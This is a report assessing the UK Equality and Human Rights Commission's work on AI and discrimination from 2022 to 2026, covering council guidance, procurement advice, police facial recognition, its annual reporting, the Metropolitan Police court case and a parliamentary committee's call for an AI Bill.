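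The Camden example is helpful for a council that wants to explain its technology to residents. The summary describes no test of Camden's systems, so it is much less helpful for finding out whether a council's software discriminates. The summary also gives no figures for how many more people the new material reached.

A second case study covers software that Maidstone and Kent councils tried out to predict which residents might become homeless. Socitm's *Predicting homelessness with AI* links to the Commission's account of it. This is a riskier use of AI, because a biased system could direct help away from people who need it. A project timeline in Maidstone Borough Council's *The One View Project* includes a Commission review of its data use, so Maidstone may have been one of the councils in the AI study.

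The early response to the September 2024 guidance was good. The inspectorate of police and fire services told the Commission that the ten-step guide was among the clearest it had seen, and the Care Quality Commission began using it to review its own approach. But the Equality and Human Rights Commission does not report whether any public body changed or abandoned an AI system because of the guidance.

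#### Help with buying AI

In March 2025 the Commission produced a short guide for public bodies in Scotland, with six discussion points on the equality impact of AI, particularly for those working with suppliers. The guide became part of the Scottish AI Playbook, a collection of advice for organisations that want to use AI responsibly.

The Commission persuaded the LGA, the ICO, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and several other organisations to work together on procurement guidance for England. They agreed that the guidance would cover data protection as well as equality, and that the LGA would own it. The LGA launched *Responsibly buying AI* on 16 April 2025, two and a half years after the study of councils began and about two weeks after the strategic plan ended.

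Two of the six sections in the LGA's guide contain questions on equality and data protection for everyone involved in a purchase. The other four are for specific jobs, one each for the people who commission a system, run the tender, assess the bids and manage the contract. Under the guide, staff should ask, for example, whether a system could do more harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, such as elderly Muslim women. They should spend more time on software that identifies vulnerable residents than on software that manages traffic. They should also repeat the assessment when a supplier adds AI to a product that the council already uses. If the council cannot manage the risks, it may decide not to buy.

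This guide addressed the weakness the Commission had found, and the LGA was well placed to get councils to read it. But it is voluntary, and councils still had to combine the different assessments themselves. In July 2026 the government announced funding for the LGA to develop a standard template covering equality, data protection and other requirements for any AI tool, according to MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026).

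### Police facial recognition

The Commission began its work on police facial recognition in 2023/24 by reviewing police policies and procedures and watching live deployments, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. It also spoke to the ICO, the police inspectorate, London's policing office and the association of police and crime commissioners. It raised its concerns with the National Police Chiefs' Council and met the council in February 2024.

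In October 2024 the Commission told the College of Policing how to strengthen draft guidance on data-driven technologies so that forces would comply fully with the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act. The next month it asked the police inspectorate for an urgent inspection of all three types of facial recognition: live recognition; retrospective searches, which compare stored images such as CCTV footage with a database; and checks in which an officer photographs someone and searches for a match on the spot.

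In March 2025 the inspectorate included an inspection of science and technology, covering facial recognition, in its programme for 2025 to 2029. The EHRC had requested a similar but narrower inspection, so its advice probably had some influence. The Commission also called for a comprehensive law on police facial recognition and discussed the matter with the policing minister. In Scotland, it worked with the Scottish Human Rights Commission and the children's commissioner to advise Police Scotland while the force was still considering live facial recognition.

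All of this was advice. In September 2022 the Commission said it was exploring how to use its powers to examine facial recognition. By March 2025 it had reported no formal investigation of a police force, and it did not go to court on the issue until after the plan had ended.

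## How the annual reports accounted for the priority, and what followed it

All three annual reports under the 2022 to 2025 plan have a section on the AI priority, and these sections mostly describe the Commission's own work. The Commission counted the bodies it had studied, the people at a webinar and the organisations that had complied with website rules, and it reported praise for its guidance. It did not measure whether AI was causing less discrimination, although its first business plan had listed this as a result it hoped for.

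### What the Commission counted

In its 2022/23 annual report, the EHRC wrote that it had tried to understand what AI meant for equality and to form partnerships, which is reasonable in the first year of a new subject. It had agreed a memorandum of understanding with the ICO on working together and sharing information about AI, and had run an international webinar with other human rights bodies. Scotland's new public register of AI systems referred to the EHRC's work on the equality duty. The only figure the EHRC gave for its own work was the 30 councils and other bodies in its study of AI in essential services. The annual report contains no initial findings from that study, although it came out in July 2023, months after the EHRC had promised them.

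The praise in that year's section is weak evidence. The Commission quoted one outside reader of its AI guidance, Zoe Viner, who called it "a critical step" towards responsible AI. Viner worked for PUBLIC, the consultancy that had advised the Commission on its AI work in 2021. The Commission named Viner's employer but did not mention PUBLIC's earlier advisory work.

The Commission had more results to report in 2023/24. The strongest was that at least 70 organisations had complied with the website accessibility rules since 2021, because each had to meet a legal standard. Its chief executive, John Kirkpatrick, also counted the Uber Eats settlement towards both the AI priority and the workplace priority. In his foreword to the EHRC report, he wrote that the Commission was playing a "critical and expanding role" in regulating AI.

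The Commission funded the Uber Eats case through a scheme for race discrimination cases. It closed the scheme to new applications in January 2024, two months before the settlement, after receiving 82 applications and funding 47 cases. It can still fund discrimination cases under its general powers.

In 2024/25 the Commission concentrated on public bodies and the police. It wrote that its new guidance was "already influencing public authorities' behaviour in a positive way". Its evidence was that the police inspectorate liked the ten-step guide and planned to use it for its own equality assessments, which did not show that any organisation had changed how it buys or runs AI. The Commission also reported that the guide had become part of a self-assessment for councils on the advice they give about adult social care, a use that has little to do with AI.

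The EHRC also picked one highlight from the three years for each of its six priorities. For AI it chose the study of councils, and the only figure it gave was the attendance at the follow-up webinar, "over 60". Elsewhere in the report, it described 97 councils as a quarter of the total, which implies a total of nearly 400. Even if everyone at the webinar came from a different council, the webinar reached only about one in six councils.

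### Could it have measured discrimination?

A fall in discrimination by AI would have been very hard to measure. Many victims don't know that software made a decision about them, and a count of known cases can mislead. If the Commission had found 5 biased systems in 2023 and 15 in 2025, discrimination might have tripled, or the Commission might have become better at finding it.

The Commission could have taken a more modest measurement by publishing the share of the 30 bodies that assessed the effect on equality before they bought AI, then asking the same bodies again in 2025. It made a similar comparison in its general review of how councils meet the equality duty, reporting that compliance appeared to have got much worse since its earlier review in 2012. It has no equivalent starting point for AI, and the next strategic plan will have the same problem unless the Commission creates one.

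The Commission reported measures of attention for other priorities as well as for AI. Under its workplace priority, for example, it reported that people had viewed its menopause guidance about 15,500 times. But it usually had more legal action to report alongside the page views for the other priorities than for AI.

### Enforcement and digital exclusion

The 2024/25 report has an "Enforcement and litigation" heading under four of the six priorities (the workplace, children and young people, good relations, and the legal framework), but not under AI or health. AI took up four of the 22 pages on the six priorities, slightly more than an equal share, so lack of space does not explain the missing heading. The Commission described consultations, partnerships and guidance under AI, while under other priorities it described a binding agreement with the Welsh Rugby Union and an investigation of whether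 the Department for Work and Pensions had failed disabled people in benefit assessments.

The Commission also narrowed its description of the priority. In 2022/23 it wanted people to be free from online harassment, keep access to essential services as these went digital, and be safe from discrimination by AI. By 2024/25 its stated focus was to stop AI from harming anyone's rights. "Digital services" remained in the title, but that year's work on digital exclusion with GPs and local health boards appeared in the health section.

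It was sensible to report the advice to GPs outside the AI section, which had never consistently covered digital exclusion. In 2022/23 the Commission named digital exclusion as a concern in that section but described no work on it. Still, anyone who judged the priority only by its own section in 2024/25 would underestimate what the Commission had done about digital services.

### Promises and reports compared

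The table compares the main promises in the business plans with the AI sections of the three annual reports. "Not found" means the Commission did not report the work in those sections.

| Aim | Promise | Result in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Online abuse | Advise on the Online Safety Bill | Reported as done |
| Online abuse | Take legal action over abuse | Not found |
| Digital exclusion | Follow up the inquiry into video links and disabled defendants (2022/23) | Not found that year; dropped from the next plan |
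| Digital exclusion | Enforce website accessibility rules | Reported as done: more than 70 organisations since 2021 |
| AI at work | Research AI in recruitment | Partly reported: enquiries into targeted job advertising, without findings |
| AI at work | Take legal action where appropriate | Partly reported: one funded case, which began before the plan and ended in a settlement |
| Rules for AI | Agree memoranda with other regulators | Reported as done with the ICO |
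| Rules for AI | Monitor councils' use of AI | Partly reported: 30 bodies studied, one general finding |
| Rules for AI | Enforce where councils fall short | Not found |
| Rules for AI | Help develop a bias-testing tool | Partly reported: a joint project in 2022/23, then advice to the Fairness Innovation Challenge |
| Rules for AI | Analyse police facial recognition | Reported as done, through reviews and observation |

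The Commission did best on work it could complete by giving advice or reaching an agreement. The exception was website accessibility, where the rules are specific enough for an inspector to test a site against them.

Annual reports don't cover everything the Commission does, so a promise missing from the table's sources may still have led to some work. The Commission may have warned a council privately, or looked at video links and found nothing worth reporting. It is less likely to have left out formal enforcement. In the same reports, it named IKEA, McDonald's and the Home Office as organisations that had signed binding agreements, and it would have had good reason to publicise a similar agreement with a council over AI.

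### The plan for 2025 to 2028

In March 2025 the Commission replaced its six priorities with three "pillars", and AI lost its place as a named priority. The EHRC's *Strategic plan 2025–28* (2025) divides the work as follows:

- core regulation, such as enforcing the public sector equality duty and the rules on reporting gender pay gaps
- agile response to new risks and opportunities
- long-term programmes on harassment in the police, fire services and armed forces, on conflicts between different people's rights, and on barriers to public services

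The new plan mentions AI under agile response, giving "ensuring AI does not lead to discrimination on the basis of race" as an example of a serious threat that the Commission will assess. This is narrower than the concern in the 2022 plan, which also covered older and disabled people, but race is only an example, so the Commission could still look at sex or age. The new plan's only other commitment on AI is to explore using it to make the Commission's own work more efficient.

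The rest of the old priority is spread across the new structure. Enforcement of the website rules is now part of core regulation, according to the web version of the EHRC's *Strategic plan 2025 to 2028* (2025). Councils' use of AI falls under the equality duty, which is also part of core regulation. Digital exclusion is part of the programme on barriers to public services, which the Commission decided to start with transport.

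The Commission's main reason for the change was money. It wrote that its budget had fallen since 2010 while Parliament had given it more duties, and it expected a nearly flat cash settlement for at least the first year. It therefore set three tests for choosing work: clear evidence of need, a contribution that only the Commission can make, and a good chance of improving matters. It said responses to its consultation supported the three long-term programmes.

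The Commission did not explain how well AI met these tests. AI seems to do well on the second, since enforcing the Equality Act is the Commission's own job. The evidence of need may have been weaker. After three years, the Commission had published very little about how often British organisations' AI systems discriminate, so it had few findings of its own to support a long-term programme.

The new plan is harder to check. In 2022 the Commission listed four vague results for AI and digital services. It now expects better understanding of the law, fewer breaches, and legislation that takes account of equality and human rights across the whole of agile response. It could meet those expectations through other work, whether it did a great deal on AI or almost nothing. The new plan also leaves the Commission free to move quickly when an opportunity comes up, as it did within five months.

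The Commission continued to work on AI under the new plan, and its most forceful AI work in 2025/26 was in court. It was also advising Parliament on AI's effects on equality at the end of 2025, according to *News at the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2026), and its chair gave evidence to MPs and peers in February 2026. The EHRC (2026) published its annual report for 2025/26, the first under the new plan, on 9 July 2026.

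### The Metropolitan Police case

The Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition since 2020 (Villegas, 2025, *Met's use of live facial recognition 'incompatible' with human rights law*). In 2024 its officers wrongly stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, at London Bridge after the cameras flagged him. With backing from the privacy group Big Brother Watch, Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, asked the High Court to review the force's use of the technology.

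The claim relied on the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state may restrict these rights only under rules that are clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use them, and tight enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. If the police could put cameras wherever they liked, someone going to a protest could not foresee when their face might be scanned, and an officer could choose the protest because of its cause. Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy had too few safeguards against officers choosing locations arbitrarily.

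In August 2025, as the Met prepared to use the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival, the Commission announced that the court had given it permission to intervene, which allowed it to put legal arguments to the judges without being a party to the case. The Commission accepted that the technology could be valuable to the police but considered the Met's policy incompatible with human rights law (Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police use of facial recognition technology must comply with human rights*). Rebecca Vincent of Big Brother Watch called the intervention "hugely welcome" (Big Brother Watch's *The Met's use of facial recognition is unlawful, regulator says* (2025)).

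The claimants lost on every ground in 2026. The judges found that the policy placed "adequate and lawful constraints" on where the police could use the cameras, and that people could reasonably foresee what might happen if they travelled through an area with cameras. The quotation comes from *Anya Proops KC and Raphael Hogarth for successful Met Commissioner*, an account by 11KBW, the chambers of two of the police's barristers.

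The Commission had said publicly that the Met's policy was unlawful, and the court rejected that argument. As 11KBW describe it, the case was about whether the rules were clear and tight enough, not whether the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. The 2020 *Bridges* ruling still requires forces to look into that question under the equality duty.

The judgment also helped with one aim of the 2022 plan, a better understanding of how human rights law applies to surveillance, although it came a year late and went against the Commission. It probably makes the Commission's call for a dedicated law on police facial recognition more important, because if the existing policy is lawful, people who want stricter limits will have to get them from Parliament or the police.

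### The Joint Committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published the report of its AI inquiry on 14 September 2026. Mary-Ann Stephenson had given evidence to the inquiry for the Commission. The committee concluded that existing law does not protect people adequately and called for an AI Bill. Rijo (2026) points out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the government had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but no bill had followed.

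The committee's main criticism was that many regulators deal with parts of AI but nobody coordinates them. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 with some responsibility for it. The committee wanted a single independent body, set up by statute, to which anyone could bring concerns about AI. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), this body would monitor harms, issue codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing.

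The committee also said that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. Stephenson's evidence that capacity holds the Commission back more than its powers do is compatible with this, because it concerns systems already in use. The Commission can examine a hiring system once it has signs that an employer's use of it is discriminatory. It mainly needs staff to do that, so more money would help. But it would need a new law to make a developer prove that the system is fair before selling it to 500 employers.

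The committee wanted developers to carry more of the responsibility. It found that current law applies mainly to the organisations that use AI, even when the developer is better placed to prevent harm. In the Uber Eats case, for example, Manjang brought his claim against Uber companies, although the face-matching software came from Microsoft. Under the committee's proposals, everyone in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for riskier systems. High-risk systems would need approval before use.

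The committee suggested banning AI that manipulates people subliminally and banning inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. A public consultation would settle the details. Rijo reports that the ban would also cover very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including by escaping human control.

A single regulator would be simpler for the public. A rejected job applicant who suspects biased software may have a discrimination complaint for the Commission and a data protection complaint for the ICO, and few applicants would know the difference. But a biased rejection is discrimination whether a manager or a program makes it, and the Commission has experience enforcing that law. A new body would need to learn to enforce it or pass such cases on. It might also compete with the Commission for money and technical staff. The committee's summary of the proposal did not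 set out how the two bodies would divide the work.

The committee thought its timing was good. A new prime minister had taken office as the inquiry was ending, and in July 2026 had promoted Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who had given evidence in February, to a post that let him attend Cabinet. The government had two months, until 14 November, to reply to the report. Three days after the deadline, a group of campaigners and experts wrote to the prime minister to complain that no reply had appeared.
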